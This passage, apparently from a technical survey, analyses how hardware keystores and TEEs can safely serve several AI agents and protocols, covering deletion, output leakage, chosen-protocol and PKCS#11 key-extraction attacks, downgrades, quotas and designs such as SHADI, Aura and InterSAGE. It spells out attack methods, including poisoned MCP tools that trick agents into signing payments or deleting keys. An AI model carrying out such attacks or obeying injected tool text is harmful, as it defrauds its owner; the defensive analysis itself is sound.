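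The invented results also show why an agent can't easily verify its own surroundings, because whoever controls the text it receives can tell it that the check passed. The inventor's device should therefore check the attestation before sending the idea, as the phone did with the payment key in the earlier example. If the check fails, the device doesn't send the idea, so the agent has nothing to leak. The agent's beliefs about the TEE then affect how well it bargains, but the idea's safety no longer depends on them. A forged attestation report could still deceive the inventor's device.

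### What does deletion have to cover?

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses what changes when a player can credibly promise to forget information. It notes that a program could break this promise by keeping hidden copies. An agent's logs, its memory files and the model's cache may all contain copies. If the agent calls a model outside the TEE, the information leaves the TEE before the agent can forget it.

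*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs have no built-in way to guarantee that data from one job is erased before the next. Operators may have to switch the GPU off and on again between negotiations.

Encrypted copies on the host's disk are less of a problem if the key existed only in the TEE's memory and the TEE destroys it. But if the host can restart an old session, a manufacturer working with the host could repeat the negotiation with different offers until it found the inventor's lowest price. The TEE therefore needs freshness protection as well as deletion, so that each session runs only once.

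Forgetting is useful for more than selling ideas, but it doesn't always help both sides. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a shop that sells the same item to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount up to €100. A shop that remembers charges €30 on the first day, then €60 if the customer bought and €30 if not. Customers who value the item at less than €60 wait for the second day, and the shop earns €45 on average. A shop that provably forgets charges €50 each day and earns €50 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from €32.50 to €25, so a shopping agent shouldn't pay extra for a merchant's promise to forget.

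### Can the result itself leak the secret?

Deletion doesn't protect anything the TEE releases. Duddu and He ran three small language models inside a real TEE, using an Intel TDX server and an H100 GPU, and asked them questions designed to extract sensitive parts of a private document. Depending on the model, 57% to 100% of the answers repeated sensitive text word for word.

They reduced this to about 1% by training the models to resist such questions and having a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite another 29.4, compared with two or three seconds for the original answer. They also padded the models' output to a fixed length, because the time a model takes can reveal how long its answer is.

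An invention would be harder to protect than the sensitive items in the test, because a paraphrase can give away an idea. Those items were mostly things like names, which the researchers had listed in advance. The leak rate, counting paraphrases, fell to between 1% and 3%, but the judge was the same kind of model as the checker and might have missed the same leaks.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which the parties agree beforehand on a short list of permitted outputs, such as "yes" and "no". A program that can return n different outputs reveals at most log₂ n bits each time. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, while a price in whole thousands up to €600,000 could reveal about nine. A hostile agent could use those bits to leak part of a secret, especially over many sessions, so the TEE should also limit how often the parties can negotiate.

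### One neutral mediator instead of two agents

The two sides could also share a single program that works for both. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side confidentially after the pair reached a deal, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted.

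Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer, but almost never changed the price. Satisfaction averaged 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. Some of the difference may come from the interview, since the control group was not interviewed.

The experiment didn't use a TEE, so participants had to trust the researchers to keep their answers private. If the mediator ran in a TEE, each side could check its code before confiding in it. But the mediator in the experiment started work only after the price was settled, when people have less reason to hide information. The battery inventor has to reveal the method before there is a price, so a mediator for that sale would still need the NDAI design's budget, conditional release and deletion.

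## What goes wrong when several protocols share one keystore?

A keystore can produce a harmful signature even when nobody breaks its hardware and every protocol that uses it is secure on its own. Designers usually judge a protocol's security assuming that its key has no other use. When two protocols share a key, that assumption is false, and a message from one may be valid in the other.

An attacker can also create the conflict deliberately. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) introduced the "chosen-protocol attack", in which the attacker writes a new protocol that uses the same key as the target protocol. The new protocol can be very strong by itself, so someone who reviews it alone may find nothing wrong. Kelsey wrote in 1997 that he had had a hard time finding real examples, but other researchers at the workshop where he presented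 the attack supplied several (quoted in Keromytis, 1997).

The attacker also has to persuade people to use the new protocol with their existing keys. That is easier with agents, because anyone can publish an MCP server with a tool that requests a signature from the agent.

### How a login can pay for an order

Suppose the shopping agent in the earlier example uses one key, d, both to log in to shops and to pay. The two protocols are simplified here to make the conflict easy to see.

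To log in, the agent receives a random 32-byte challenge, c, from the shop, and the keystore returns the signature Sign_d(c). The shop uses a new challenge each time, so a thief can't reuse an old signature. To pay, the agent hashes the order with SHA-256, which also gives 32 bytes, and the keystore returns Sign_d(H(order)). The payment provider checks the signature against the order. An attacker without the key can't defeat either protocol when it is used alone.

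With a shared key, the attack takes five steps:

1. The attacker sets up a small online shop that the agent visits to compare prices.
2. The attacker writes an order for €100 of gift cards from a different shop, charged to the phone's owner and sent to the attacker, and computes its hash, h = H(order).
3. When the agent logs in to the attacker's shop, the attacker sends h as the challenge.
4. The agent passes h to the keystore, which returns Sign_d(h).
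5. The attacker sends the order and the signature to the payment provider, which hashes the order, gets h, and accepts the payment.

The agent can't detect the trick by looking at the challenge, because a SHA-256 hash looks like a random number. Requiring a fingerprint may not help, since the owner would think they were approving a login. The attack misuses the key without extracting it from the hardware.

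Making the keystore hash everything again before signing doesn't solve the problem. If both protocols give the keystore 32 bytes, the login and a genuine payment both produce Sign_d(H(h)).

*Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a similar attack on people. A pornography site asks a visitor to prove their age by signing a random challenge with their phone. The challenge is actually the transaction data for gold coins that the site's owners are buying from a dealer, and the visitor is billed for them. Such conflicts can also arise when nobody designs a protocol as a trap. Anderson adds that international standards in the 1990s had a flaw of this kind, because an attacker could combine the standard for digital signatures with the one for authentication.

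### Separate keys and labelled messages

The simplest remedy is to use a separate key for each protocol. The payment provider then has only the payment key's public half, so it rejects any signature made with the login key. Extra keys add little burden on a phone, since the keystore can hold any number of them as encrypted blobs. But the owner has to register each public key with the parties that will check its signatures.

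The other remedy is to put a label inside whatever the key signs. This is one form of domain separation, which makes keys or signed messages specific to one purpose. The two signatures become

login: Sign_d(H("login-v1" ‖ c))

payment: Sign_d(H("payment-v1" ‖ order))

If the attacker now sends the order's hash as a challenge, the keystore signs a hash of "login-v1" followed by that value. The payment provider expects a hash of "payment-v1" followed by the order. To make these hashes match, the attacker would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find with known general methods.

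Labels only work if every protocol that uses the key adds one. Suppose the payment protocol adds a label but the login protocol still signs any 32 bytes it receives. An attacker can compute H("payment-v1" ‖ order) and send it as the login challenge to get a valid payment signature. The keystore should add the label and compute the hash itself, and refuse to sign a hash supplied by the caller.

The labels also have to be unambiguous. If one protocol uses the label "pay" and another uses "payout", a message beginning with "out" in the first protocol could produce the same bytes as a message in the second. Designers can prevent this by giving all labels the same length or by recording each label's length in front of it.

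*PCM* (2026) applies domain separation to messages between agents. In its protocol, one key signs messages, grants and log checkpoints. Messages and grants are structured text with a type field set to `pcm.message.v0` or `pcm.grant.v0`. Checkpoints are lines that end with a line-feed character, which never appears in an encoded message or grant. *PCM* includes a short proof that the key never signs the same bytes for two of these purposes.

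The proof depends on strict parsing. For example, software must reject a message with two type fields, because two programs might otherwise each use a different one. The proof also covers only the protocol's own messages. If the protocol's signing key were also the login key for a website that could send challenges of any length, the site could get a complete grant signed by sending it as a challenge.

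### Deriving a key for each purpose

A keystore can also derive separate keys from one master secret, K, with a key derivation function:

K_label = KDF(K, label), where label = agent ‖ protocol ‖ purpose

The shopping agent's payment key would have the label "shopping ‖ AP2 ‖ payment", and the coding agent's key might have "coding ‖ Git ‖ commit". For signatures, the keystore uses the derivation's output as the seed of a key pair, so each label has its own public key. A thief who gets the master secret K can calculate every key, but the derivation works in only one direction, so the commit key can't be used to calculate the payment key or K.

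Deriving a separate key for each label doesn't help if one caller can request another's label. Labels aren't secret, so a poisoned tool could get the coding agent to request a signature under "shopping ‖ AP2 ‖ payment". If the keystore accepted the label as given, it would return a valid payment signature. So the keystore has to fill in the agent's name itself, using an identity that the agent can't change.

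The protocol part of the label is harder to check, because the keystore can't identify which protocol a message comes from. An agent misled by an attacker could submit a login challenge under the payment label. To prevent this, the keystore has to parse enough of the message to confirm that it is an order, or build the signed message itself from separate fields such as the price and the seller.

In some designs, a single misused signature can also expose a key. *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators* (2026) examines a way to use a hardware signing token, such as a smart card, for website logins. The software asks the token, through the PKCS#11 interface, to sign the hash of a fixed label. It then derives a master key for the user's logins from the signature:

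σ = Sign_token(H(label))

K_master = KDF(σ)

The token always produces the same signature for the same input, so the software can recreate the master key when needed. But a malicious program can submit the same hash while appearing to sign an ordinary document. If the user enters their PIN in the usual window, the program gets the signature σ and can calculate K_master offline. The token's private key remains safe, but the attacker has the key that protects the logins.

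The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of the basic design and proposes a hardened version in which the token never reveals a reusable value. A fixed label doesn't provide domain separation if any program can get the token to sign it.

### Safe commands that leak a key in combination

The conflicts so far have involved a single command, signing. Keystores also offer commands for backing up keys, importing them and decrypting data, and an attacker can combine these to extract a key. The best-known examples come from PKCS#11.

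PKCS#11 can "wrap" a key, which means encrypting it under another key so that the owner can store a backup outside the device. It can also decrypt data and return the plaintext. Both commands are useful, and neither reveals a protected key by itself. Focardi and Luccio (2021) recount, in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, how Clulow combined them in the early 2000s. If k₁ is the protected key and k₂ a key that can both wrap and decrypt, then

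Wrap: C = Enc_k₂(k₁)

Decrypt: Dec_k₂(C) = k₁

Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, describe an attack that extracts a protected key in three calls: generate a new key with permission to both wrap and decrypt, wrap the protected key with it, and decrypt the result. The device treats the wrapped key as ordinary encrypted data and returns the plaintext, which is the protected key. The attacker needs access to the interface but doesn't have to find a memory bug or tamper with the hardware.

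Forbidding any key from having both permissions blocks only one version of the attack. If the device lets callers import keys, an attacker can import a wrapping key whose value they already know, wrap the protected key with it, and decrypt the copy on their own computer. An attacker may also be able to wrap a key and import it again with different permissions. Checking such combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical, because a keystore with 20 commands has 8,000 sequences of three commands, before counting the choice of keys.

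Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010) automated the search for attacks in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*. Their tool, Tookan, tests a real device to learn which commands it supports and what limits it applies. It then builds a model of the device, which another program searches for a sequence of commands that reveals a key. Tookan runs that sequence on the device to confirm that the attack works.

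They tested 17 commercial tokens and found 9 vulnerable. The other 8 offered severely restricted functions. Steel (2011), one of the team, later reported in a talk that 10 of 18 tokens were vulnerable. Every tested device that could wrap protected keys was vulnerable to at least one attack.

Some of these failures didn't require combining commands. The project's table shows the first attack that Tookan found on each device, and on 7 of the 10 vulnerable tokens, that attack simply read a key that the standard required the token to withhold. One of them, Sata's DKey, was vulnerable to all five kinds of attack that the team looked for. These products date from around 2010, so the counts don't indicate how many current tokens are vulnerable.

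OASIS, which maintains the standard, has been slow to address the problem. Focardi and Luccio criticised a 2014 usage guide for its assurance that "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". The sentence still appears in OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025). It is literally true because nobody can remove the label "sensitive" from the key, but Clulow's attack reveals the key's value without changing the label.

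Bong (2025), a co-editor of the standard, lists a command for "authenticated" unwrapping among the changes in version 3.2, which OASIS (2026) put out for public review until May 2026. Authenticated encryption can reveal whether someone has altered a wrapped key. That alone wouldn't stop Clulow's attack, in which the attacker only asks the device to decrypt the unaltered key.

PKCS#11 offers one useful defence. An owner can set a key so that the device will wrap it only with keys an administrator has marked as trusted. Focardi and Luccio built a complete configuration around this option, with three user roles. Applications use the full interface, key managers create the wrapping keys, and a security officer marks those keys as trusted. The managers must never let a wrapping key encrypt or decrypt ordinary data.

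Focardi and Luccio modelled the main PKCS#11 commands in Tamarin, an automated prover, and showed that in their configuration an attacker who takes over an application can't extract the protected keys. The proof covers any number of users, keys and sessions, but assumes that the managers and the security officer follow the rules. They also showed how to apply the configuration to Amazon's CloudHSM service. The proof covers only key theft, so an attacker who controls the application can still sign with any key the application may use.

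Developers could repeat the PKCS#11 mistakes as they add tools to an agent keystore. Suppose the phone first gets a tool for backing up keys to a new phone, and later one that lets the coding agent decrypt configuration files. Each tool may pass its own security review, but if the decryption tool can use the backup key, a poisoned MCP server could have the coding agent back up the payment key and then decrypt the copy. Reviewers therefore have to check each new tool together with all the existing ones.

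### Downgrade to a weaker protocol

In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets someone to use an older or weaker protocol that both sides still support. Suppose version 1 of the payment protocol signs a bare hash and version 2 adds a label. A hostile shop could claim to support only version 1. Even if the agent refuses to use it, the login attack works if the payment provider accepts version 1 from the same key and the login protocol signs bare challenges.

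Bank cards had a similar problem when Britain moved from magnetic stripes to chips in the mid-2000s. According to *Protocols*, a gang tapped the wires of card readers at perhaps 200 filling stations and filmed customers entering their PINs. It put the stolen data on thousands of magnetic-stripe cards and used them in countries where cash machines still read stripes, so it didn't need to copy the chips. Samsung's newer phones, described earlier, had the same weakness, because attackers could make them use an old format for key blobs.

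Adding a version number to the signed message doesn't prevent a downgrade if the key can still be used to sign messages in the old version. It is safer to create a new key for each incompatible version and have the payment provider stop accepting the old key. Android prevents keys from working after someone reinstalls an older operating system, but this doesn't prevent a downgrade of the agent protocol.

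If the provider retired the old key immediately, the agent couldn't buy from shops that haven't upgraded. The provider could instead keep accepting the old key during a transition, but only for small purchases. This would limit the possible loss, though the weakness would remain.

### Exhausted quotas

Limiting the number of signatures reduces the harm an attacker can do with a key. The signing system built by Sambrook and Sovio blocks further requests once the agent reaches the session's maximum number of signing operations. Android has supported keys with a limited number of uses since Android 12, according to the Android Open Source Project.

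If several agents share a signing quota, one of them can lock out the others. Suppose a phone allows 20 signatures an hour in total. An attacker without access to the payment key could use a poisoned tool to make a coding agent sign 20 worthless commits, and the shopping agent would then be unable to pay until the next hour.

Other shared resources can run out in the same way. A PKCS#11 token may limit how many sessions an application can open, so two agents in one application would compete for them. Secure chips are also slow, so one agent's large encryption requests could delay another agent's signing request. The keystore should give each agent its own quota and a fair share of processing time.

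A quota per session isn't enough if an agent can easily start new sessions. Sambrook and Sovio's system creates a new session for each turn of a conversation. An agent with a limit of 5 signatures per session could therefore sign 500 times in 100 turns. An additional daily limit for each agent would prevent this, although it wouldn't limit the value of each payment.

### Callers the keystore cannot tell apart

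Separate labels and quotas work only if the keystore can identify the agent making each request, and existing keystores often can't. When they can't, each agent effectively has the permissions of all the others, and the keystore's log doesn't show which agent was responsible.

PKCS#11 gives the same access to every agent that has the PIN. According to the OASIS usage guide, once someone logs in with the PIN as the "normal user", the interface doesn't restrict which of the token's cryptographic operations they can perform. If one agent logs out, any others in the same program lose access too.

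Separate programs can also interfere with one another. In an example from the guide, one program stores an object on a token, and another searches for it and deletes it. That object is public, but a program logged in as the normal user can change private objects too. If both agents had the token's PIN, a poisoned tool could therefore make the coding agent delete the payment key. The owner could then no longer pay with the key, even though nobody had stolen or misused it.

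Giving each program its own key handles doesn't stop one program from using or deleting another's key, because a program gets a handle to the key when it searches for it. The token has to check whether the program has permission to use or delete the key.

### Conditions for safe sharing

A keystore that several agents and protocols share should meet at least these conditions:

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
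|---|---|
| The keystore identifies each agent by something the agent can't change, and chooses the agent's part of the label itself | The coding agent requests a signature under the shopping agent's label |
| Each key serves one protocol and purpose, or everything it signs contains an unambiguous label | A payment provider accepts a login signature as a payment |
| The keystore builds and hashes the labelled message itself | An attacker hides the hash of an order in a login challenge |
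| No permitted sequence of commands reveals a protected key | An agent wraps the payment key and decrypts the copy |
| Keys can't sign under retired protocol versions, and the parties checking signatures reject those versions | An attacker makes the agent fall back to an unlabelled payment |
| Each agent has its own quota and a fair share of the keystore's capacity | The coding agent uses up the signatures that the shopping agent needs |
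| Only a key's owner can delete it or change its rules | One agent destroys another's key |

Identifying the agent is the most basic condition, because the keystore can't enforce separate labels, quotas or ownership without it. The conditions also have to cover future protocols, because a keystore that is safe with its current protocols may become unsafe when someone installs a plug-in that uses an existing key in a new way. New protocols should therefore get new keys by default.

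Requiring the keystore to hash messages itself would probably cause the most disruption. Many existing programs compute the hash themselves and ask the hardware only to sign it, so they would stop working. The keystore could make an exception and sign bare hashes for those programs, but only with keys that no other protocol uses or accepts.

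## How could keystores be extended to serve many agent protocols?

Existing keystores usually can't tell agents apart or recognise which protocol a message belongs to. Engineers have proposed several ways to change this, some of them long before language-model agents existed. Four questions bring out the differences between the designs:

- What identifies the caller?
- Does the agent receive the secret itself, a key handle, or only a finished result such as a signature?
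- What keeps one protocol's keys and messages apart from another's?
- Does the policy check, the code that decides whether to allow a request, run inside the protected hardware or on the host?

### On-board Credentials

Phones had TEEs for years before outside developers could do much with them, because phone makers kept them for their own purposes, such as enforcing the lock that ties a subsidised phone to one network. Researchers at Nokia built On-board Credentials to open the TEE to outside developers, and Kostiainen, Ekberg and colleagues presented it in *On-board credentials with open provisioning* (2009). Nokia later made it available on Symbian and Windows Phone 8 phones, according to Ekberg, Kostiainen and Asokan in *The Untapped Potential of Trusted Execution Environments on Mobile Devices*.

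Each credential consisted of a program and a secret. A bank, for example, could supply its own algorithm for one-time passwords together with a customer's key. The program ran on a small interpreter inside the TEE. Any developer could install a credential with the phone user's permission, without approval from a central authority.

The interpreter therefore had to protect a bank's program from a stranger's. It ran one program at a time, limited how long each could run, and gave each a different key for encrypting stored data. Asokan (2012), in *On-board Credentials*, gives the derivation as

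K_seal = KDF(D, H(program))

where D is a device secret held in the TEE and H is a hash function. As with sealing in SGX, a modified program gets a different key. The program's own code identifies it, so the host has no list of approved programs for an attacker to edit.

A company could also deliver a secret to particular programs, in three messages:

1. The company creates a random "family" key, F, and encrypts it with the phone's certified public key, so that only the TEE can read it.
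2. It encrypts the secret with F and sends it.
3. It sends the hash of each program that may use the secret, also protected with F.

The TEE then derives a local key, L = KDF(F, D), to protect the secret on that phone. For each approved program, it encrypts a copy of L under a key derived from D and the program's hash. When a program starts, the interpreter hashes it, recovers L and unlocks the secret. A program outside the family can't unlock the secret because the TEE hasn't encrypted a copy of L for it.

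On the phone that has two agents, a payment company could install one such program to sign AP2 purchases, and the shopping agent's developer could install another to sign Agent Cards. Both would run in the same TEE, but neither could read the other's key.

A credential program can also enforce rules that a fixed interface doesn't support. Ekberg and colleagues built one for train stations without gates, where travellers check themselves in and inspectors make random checks. A dishonest traveller could stop the phone from reporting trips on which no inspector appeared. The program therefore tied a counter to its signatures so that the transport company could account for each one, and the company remotely controlled how high the counter could go. More than 100 people used the program in a trial on New York's transit system. A spending limit for an agent needs a similar program that keeps a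 running total and refuses to sign anything that would take the total over the limit.

However, ordinary apps started these programs and supplied their inputs. An attacker who controlled the host could run the genuine payment program on their own order, and only the rules inside the program would limit the damage. The host also stored the program's encrypted data, so a counter kept there would need protection against the host restoring an older copy.

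Some phones offered the same interface with weaker protection. Asokan explains that on the Nokia N9, the interpreter ran in an ordinary operating-system process, and the hardware protected only stored secrets and the phone's identity. The software chose the strongest version that worked on each phone. A payment provider relying on such a program would therefore need evidence of where the program runs, as well as where its key is stored.

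Opening a TEE to outsiders also creates new ways to attack it. Afanasyeva and Ekberg's *Security vulnerability found in On-Board Credentials validation activity* reports a flaw in the installation protocol that could compromise the integrity of outsiders' programs, which the developers then corrected. Kostiainen's dissertation, *On-board Credentials*, argues that openness need not reduce security or usability. The flaw doesn't refute that, but it shows that the installation protocol needs as much scrutiny as the isolation. The On-board Credentials project ran from 2005 to 2013, according to Aalto University's Secure Systems group.

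### A common interface and a way to install programs

GlobalPlatform, a standards organisation for secure chips and TEEs, has specified a keystore that apps can call in the same way on different hardware. Omer and Laitinen's *Implementation of GlobalPlatform TPS Keystore using OPTEE* describes a version for OP-TEE, an open-source TEE based on TrustZone. An app calls the common client interface, and a connector passes the request to the keystore, which decodes it and carries out the cryptographic operation inside the TEE. The keystore could instead be on a separate secure chip or a TPM, and apps would still call the same interface.

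With a common interface, agent developers wouldn't have to write new code for each kind of hardware, but the interface doesn't by itself separate agents or protocols. If a keystore signs any 32 bytes it receives, the login attack described earlier works just as well through a common interface.

Pei and colleagues describe the Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) architecture for installing programs in a TEE. A manager on a remote server decides which trusted programs a device should have. A broker on the host relays the manager's messages to a module inside the TEE, which checks their signatures against keys it already trusts, so a compromised broker can't install a program of its own choosing. Anyone can run a manager, but a device accepts its instructions only if the device's maker or administrator has approved the manager's key, whereas On-board Credentials needed only the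 user's permission.

A hostile host can still block messages, including updates to an agent's rules. The TEE may depend on a timer on the host to trigger its checks for new policies. If the phone's owner lowers the shopping agent's limit from 120 to 50 euros but the host blocks the update, the TEE keeps applying the old limit. Pei and colleagues suggest using attestation to reveal that the TEE's state is outdated, so that other parties can refuse to deal with it. For example, a payment provider could require the latest policy version.

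The manager is an attractive target because an attacker who takes it over may be able to install malicious programs on many devices. Devices can restrict which programs each manager may install, and managers can publish their releases in a public log, which makes unexpected releases easier to spot.

The IETF's steering group approved the TEEP protocol on 6 March 2026, over eight years after the working group adopted it, according to IESG's *Protocol Action* (2026). Several open-source implementations exist. In June, the working group had closed but the protocol still awaited publication, according to the IETF's *Concluded WG Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (teep)* page.

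### SHADI: a secret for one verified process

SHADI is a program for running agents in a sandbox on an ordinary computer, from the open-source project AGNTCY. It stores secrets in the operating system's existing keystore and controls which process can get them. AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes the path from the store to a tool. In this example, the shopping agent needs a checkout tool to use a shop's access token:

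1. Before the agent starts, SHADI fixes the rules for its files, network access and secrets. The agent can't change them afterwards.
2. SHADI starts the agent in the sandbox, opens a temporary broker, and gives the agent the broker's address and a nonce.
3. The agent starts the checkout tool as a child process.
4. The tool contacts the broker and presents the nonce.
5. The broker checks the tool's process and the path of its program file. It can also compare the file's hash with an expected value.
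6. If everything matches, the broker reads the token from the store, releases it once and closes the channel.

The agent never receives the token, so hidden text on a web page can't make the agent reveal it. This suits bearer tokens.

SHADI's rules distinguish four actions:

| Action | What the process can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Read the secret | A script reads a shop's access token |
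| Use | Perform a narrower operation that depends on the secret | A tool opens an encrypted purchase history |
| Delegate to a child | Have SHADI send the secret to an approved child process | The agent starts the checkout tool but never sees the token |
| Sign or authenticate | Get a signature or login without reading the secret | An agent signs its Agent Card |

These distinctions are useful because most desktop keystores offer little between full access and none. AGNTCY recommends that programs driven by language models avoid "disclose" wherever a safer action is available. But "sign or authenticate" works only where the platform supports it, and the documented path for delegating to a child covers macOS and Linux but not Windows.

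A program's path is also a weak form of identity. Anyone who can replace the file at that path can get the secret, unless the owner has turned on the hash check. The hash doesn't help much if the tool is a Python script, because the running program file is then the Python interpreter, not the script. Even a correctly identified tool takes its instructions from the agent, which a web page may have misled.

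SHADI can also derive signing keys for agents from a person's existing identity key or another secret:

seed = KDF(human secret, agent name)

This derivation gives each agent its own key pair but includes no label for the protocol or purpose. A shopping agent that used the same key for both A2A and AP2 would have the conflict between protocols described in the previous section. Anyone who copied the human secret could also recreate every agent's key.

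AGNTCY lists protection against a fully compromised operating system or kernel as a non-goal. That is reasonable for a tool that has to run on ordinary computers, where the broker relies on the kernel to identify the process that contacts it. An attacker who controlled the kernel could misidentify that process to the broker or read the token from the checkout tool's memory.

SHADI can use 1Password, a commercial password manager, as its store. On a server with nobody present to unlock the vault, SHADI reads a service-account token from an environment variable, so anyone who copies that token may get all the secrets it covers. 1Password's own product for SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers, is stricter because it keeps the private key in the 1Password app. The app asks the user to approve the requesting program and then returns only a signature. This design could work well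 for a coding agent, but it handles only one protocol, and the approval check runs on the host.

### Aura: a key for each agent on a phone

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Aura, a mobile operating system built around agents. A system agent interprets the user's request and assigns tasks to agents that belong to individual apps. A component called the Agent Kernel sits between the system agent and the app agents and checks their messages and sensitive actions.

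When the user installs an app agent, the Agent Kernel has the TEE create a new key pair and keeps an opaque handle to the private key. A central registry then signs an identity card for the agent:

card = Sign_registry(agent ID ‖ public key ‖ permissions)

The agent can never request more than these permissions, which include the internet domains it can contact. The registry can refuse unreasonable permissions, such as camera access for a calculator.

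To sign something, the agent sends a request with its handle. The Agent Kernel gets the caller's process ID, user ID and security label from the operating system, not from the agent, and compares them with the identity attached to the handle. If the coding agent copied the shopping agent's handle, the Agent Kernel would reject its request. This check meets the most basic condition for safe sharing, provided the operating system hasn't been compromised.

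The Agent Kernel starts only if its code matches the expected measurement, and it can produce attestation tokens to prove this. But a hostile operating-system kernel could attach the shopping agent's process ID and user ID to the attacker's message, so the measured code would run correctly but with false information about the sender.

Each app agent has a single key of its own, which is used both to authenticate the agent and to sign the observations it reports, such as a price quote. The published description doesn't specify a label that separates the two uses.

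Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 80 tasks from an existing benchmark and compared it with Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial agent that reads the screen and simulates touches. Attacks on high-risk tasks succeeded 4.4% of the time with Aura. The figure for Doubao is about 40% in the abstract but over 50% in the introduction. Aura completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, compared with roughly 75% for Doubao. These results compare two complete systems, and replacing screenshots with structured messages may account for much of the difference, so they aren't evidence about the key handling.

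### InterSAGE: one kernel that signs for an agent

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the same Tsinghua University team, extends the idea beyond phones. It adds identity, permissions and signed records to existing protocols such as MCP and A2A. A key custodian, called a "kernel", holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. This kernel can run on the agent's machine or as a remote service, and need not be part of the operating system's kernel.

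The design offers three tiers of key protection. The lowest is a file that only one user account can read, the middle is the operating system's keychain, and the highest is a TEE. InterSAGE states that the key never leaves the local trust boundary in any tier, but that boundary differs greatly between tiers. In the lowest tier, an agent running under the same account as the kernel can read the key file directly. The paper also describes the middle tier as hardware-backed, but one of its examples is DPAPI, a Windows service that decrypts stored data and returns the plaintext to the program. The key would therefore be in ordinary memory while the kernel signed.

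InterSAGE handles delegation better than Android's key grants, which have no field for a purpose or end date. Suppose the shopping agent creates a helper to compare prices. The helper gets its own key, and its permissions must be a subset of the shopping agent's. Its identity card expires no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the helper's. When two agents communicate, the session allows only

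S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

where S_A and S_B are the permissions on their cards and S_policy is what the receiving agent's own rules allow. A mistake in those rules can therefore never give an agent more power than its card does.

The signing itself needs more work. One agent key signs login nonces, records of the agent's actions and records of its model usage, but the printed formulas contain no labels showing which of these is being signed. Zou and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can't forge its action records because it never holds the key, but this is true only if the kernel builds each record itself. If the kernel signs whatever bytes the agent submits, a misled agent could get a false record signed.

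The login protocol has a further problem. Agent A's kernel chooses a nonce n_A and signs it, and agent B's kernel does the same with n_B:

σ_A = Sign_A(n_A) and σ_B = Sign_B(n_B)

Normally each side signs a nonce that the other side chose, which proves that the signature is new. Here neither does, so an attacker who recorded B's reply to one agent could replay it to another that hadn't seen it. The two kernels then calculate a shared secret:

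k = H(n_A ‖ σ_A ‖ n_B ‖ σ_B)

The agents send each other all four values, so an eavesdropper can calculate k too, unless something like TLS encrypts the connection. Signing a label, both nonces and both agents' names would prevent the replay, and a Diffie-Hellman exchange would give the agents a secret that an eavesdropper couldn't calculate. InterSAGE describes itself as a positioning paper and leaves detailed proofs and benchmarks for later, so there is still time to make these changes.

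InterSAGE's threat model assumes that the kernel holding the key is intact. It also excludes prompt injection that leads an agent to misuse a permission it legitimately has.

### Why a protected key can still obey the host

Suppose the phone's payment key is in a TEE, but an ordinary Android program checks that each order is for no more than 120 euros before passing it to the TEE. An attacker who controls Android's kernel could change that program to approve every order, or skip it and submit an order directly. The TEE can't detect either attack, so it would return a valid signature for a well-formed order of 11,900 euros.

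The attacker still can't copy the key, and loses access to it once the owner regains control of the phone.

A check on the host still works against an attacker who hasn't taken over the kernel. If a poisoned tool leads the coding agent to request a payment, the Android program can refuse. Tricking an agent with text is much easier than taking over a kernel, so this check is a sensible first step.

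Moving the check into the TEE prevents the attacker from changing or skipping it. But the check can still go wrong if the host supplies its inputs:

| Rule | Information the check needs | Could a hostile host falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| No order above 120 euros | The order | No, if the TEE reads the order and builds the signed message itself |
| Only purchases within the owner's signed limits | The limits and the owner's public key | It can't alter them, but it might supply an older version |
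| No more than 300 euros in total | The amount spent so far | Yes, without freshness protection |
| No purchases after Friday | The time | Yes, if the TEE uses the host's clock |
| Only the shopping agent may pay | The caller's identity | Yes, if it comes from the host's kernel |
| The owner must approve | Proof of approval | It can't forge a fingerprint check, but it might show the owner a different order |

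Pei and colleagues mention a trusted user interface as a remedy for the last problem. The TEE controls the display, so the host can't change what the owner sees.

The caller's identity is harder to protect, because agents on a phone normally run outside the TEE. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes one way to improve on checking the program's path. A protected component inside the application's process obtains hardware-backed evidence of its own code, the application's code and an endpoint for receiving secrets. The party that holds the secret verifies this evidence and encrypts the secret to that endpoint. The evidence identifies the code that the process loaded, regardless of its file name. Like other attestation, it doesn't cover what happens to the agent afterwards.

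A server could instead run each agent in its own confidential virtual machine and the keystore in another. On Arm's CCA, the Realm Management Monitor, rather than the host, could then identify the caller. The CAEC prototype described earlier already matches realms by identifiers that the host can't forge, although it isn't a keystore.

### What would the check add to the TCB?

A keystore that only signs hashes can be very small. To check AP2 purchases, the protected code would also need to parse orders, verify the owner's signature on the limits, check each order against those limits, and store a running total. Each additional protocol would need its own parser and rules, which developers would have to update as the protocol changed.

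Adding parsers is risky because they process untrusted data, and a memory bug in one could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. The flaw in Huawei's keystore described earlier let researchers take over the rest of the phone's secure world. If KeyMint contained parsers for A2A and AP2, a bug in the A2A parser could expose the payment key, even though A2A doesn't handle payments.

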